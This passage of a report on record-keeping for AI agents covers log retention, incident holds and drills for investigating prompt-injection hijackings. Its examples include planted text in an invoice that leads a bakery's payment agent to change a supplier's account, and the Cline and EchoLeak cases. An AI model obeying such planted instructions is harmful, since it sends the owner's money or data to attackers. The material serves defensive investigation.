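|---|---|---|
| Index: times, tool names, versions, accounts, approvals, hashes and bindings | Two years | Security staff |
| Full text: model input and output, content items, tool arguments and results, memory writes | 90 days, or one year if the agent can pay, publish or change access | Two people together, with a log of each access |
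| Incident hold: everything connected with a suspected hijacking | Until the case closes | Named investigators |

The common default of keeping logs for 30 days is too short for a slow attack. In the Cline case, the unauthorised release came 20 days after the planted issue, which would have left ten days to notice the problem and copy the log. Keeping logs for a year also leaves time to check them when a flaw such as EchoLeak becomes public months after someone reported it.

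Even a year may be too short to keep records when planted text enters an agent's memory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that logs may expire before anyone recognises an attack that builds up gradually. A framework doesn't need to keep everything for longer to avoid this, but for as long as a memory entry exists, it should keep the item the entry came from and the record of the tool call that saved it. The bakery could then trace the changed account to the invoice even if it discovered the change two years later.

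Any member of the security staff should be able to start an incident hold on suspicion alone, because the records may be deleted before anyone confirms a hijacking. The hold should cover the suspected run, the earlier runs that wrote to the memory it used, and any other run that read the same item. Searching the index for the item's hash would find exact copies, and searching for its sender or address might find altered ones. The framework should copy these records to storage the agent can't reach, and the company should ask its providers to preserve theirs. Someone outside the investigation should review the hold every month so that a forgotten case doesn't keep employees' mail in storage indefinitely.

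A reasonable default would be to keep the index for every agent, and to keep the full text on the deployer's own systems for any agent that can pay, publish or change access. Framework makers may object that full logging by default exposes customers who never asked for it. That objection is fair for an agent that only summarises documents, but weaker for one that can spend money, because its owner will need to explain any payment that goes wrong.

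### Testing the set in a drill

A company can test whether its records are good enough by staging an incident. Zhao outlines such a test but did not run it. The tester creates known violations with complete records, removes some of the evidence, and checks whether investigators still reach the right verdict.

The bakery could do this with a copy of its agent, a fake bank and invented suppliers. One team would prepare the cases, and another would investigate them using only the records the framework had kept.

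| Case | What the investigators should conclude |
|---|---|
| Harmless planted text changes the payee, and all records survive | The payee's account came from the invoice, and the agent did what the hidden text asked |
| The agent pays the wrong supplier, with no planted text | The records contain no sign of an injection |
| An employee asked for the new account | The user authorised the change |
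| The binding for "in-3" is missing | They can't establish which item the agent cited |
| Somebody removes a payment from the log and seals the log again | The bank's log contains a payment that the agent's log lacks |

The score should give credit for rightly declining to answer, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a finding. The bakery should also include runs in which nothing went wrong, to see how often the team reports a hijacking that didn't happen. It should time each investigation. The people who prepared the cases shouldn't write the searches. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the planted failures and the questions about them for their own drills, and they note this as a weakness.

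Some of the most useful checks are mundane. The team should rebuild a complete model input from its references and compare the hash. It should open an encrypted entry while the usual key holder is away, and start a hold on day 29 to see whether the records still exist on day 31. It should also restart the machine halfway through a case to check whether the framework keeps anything important in a temporary folder.

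A few successful drills don't prove much. A team that passes all ten drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A single failure is more informative because it identifies a record that the framework should start keeping before a real attack.
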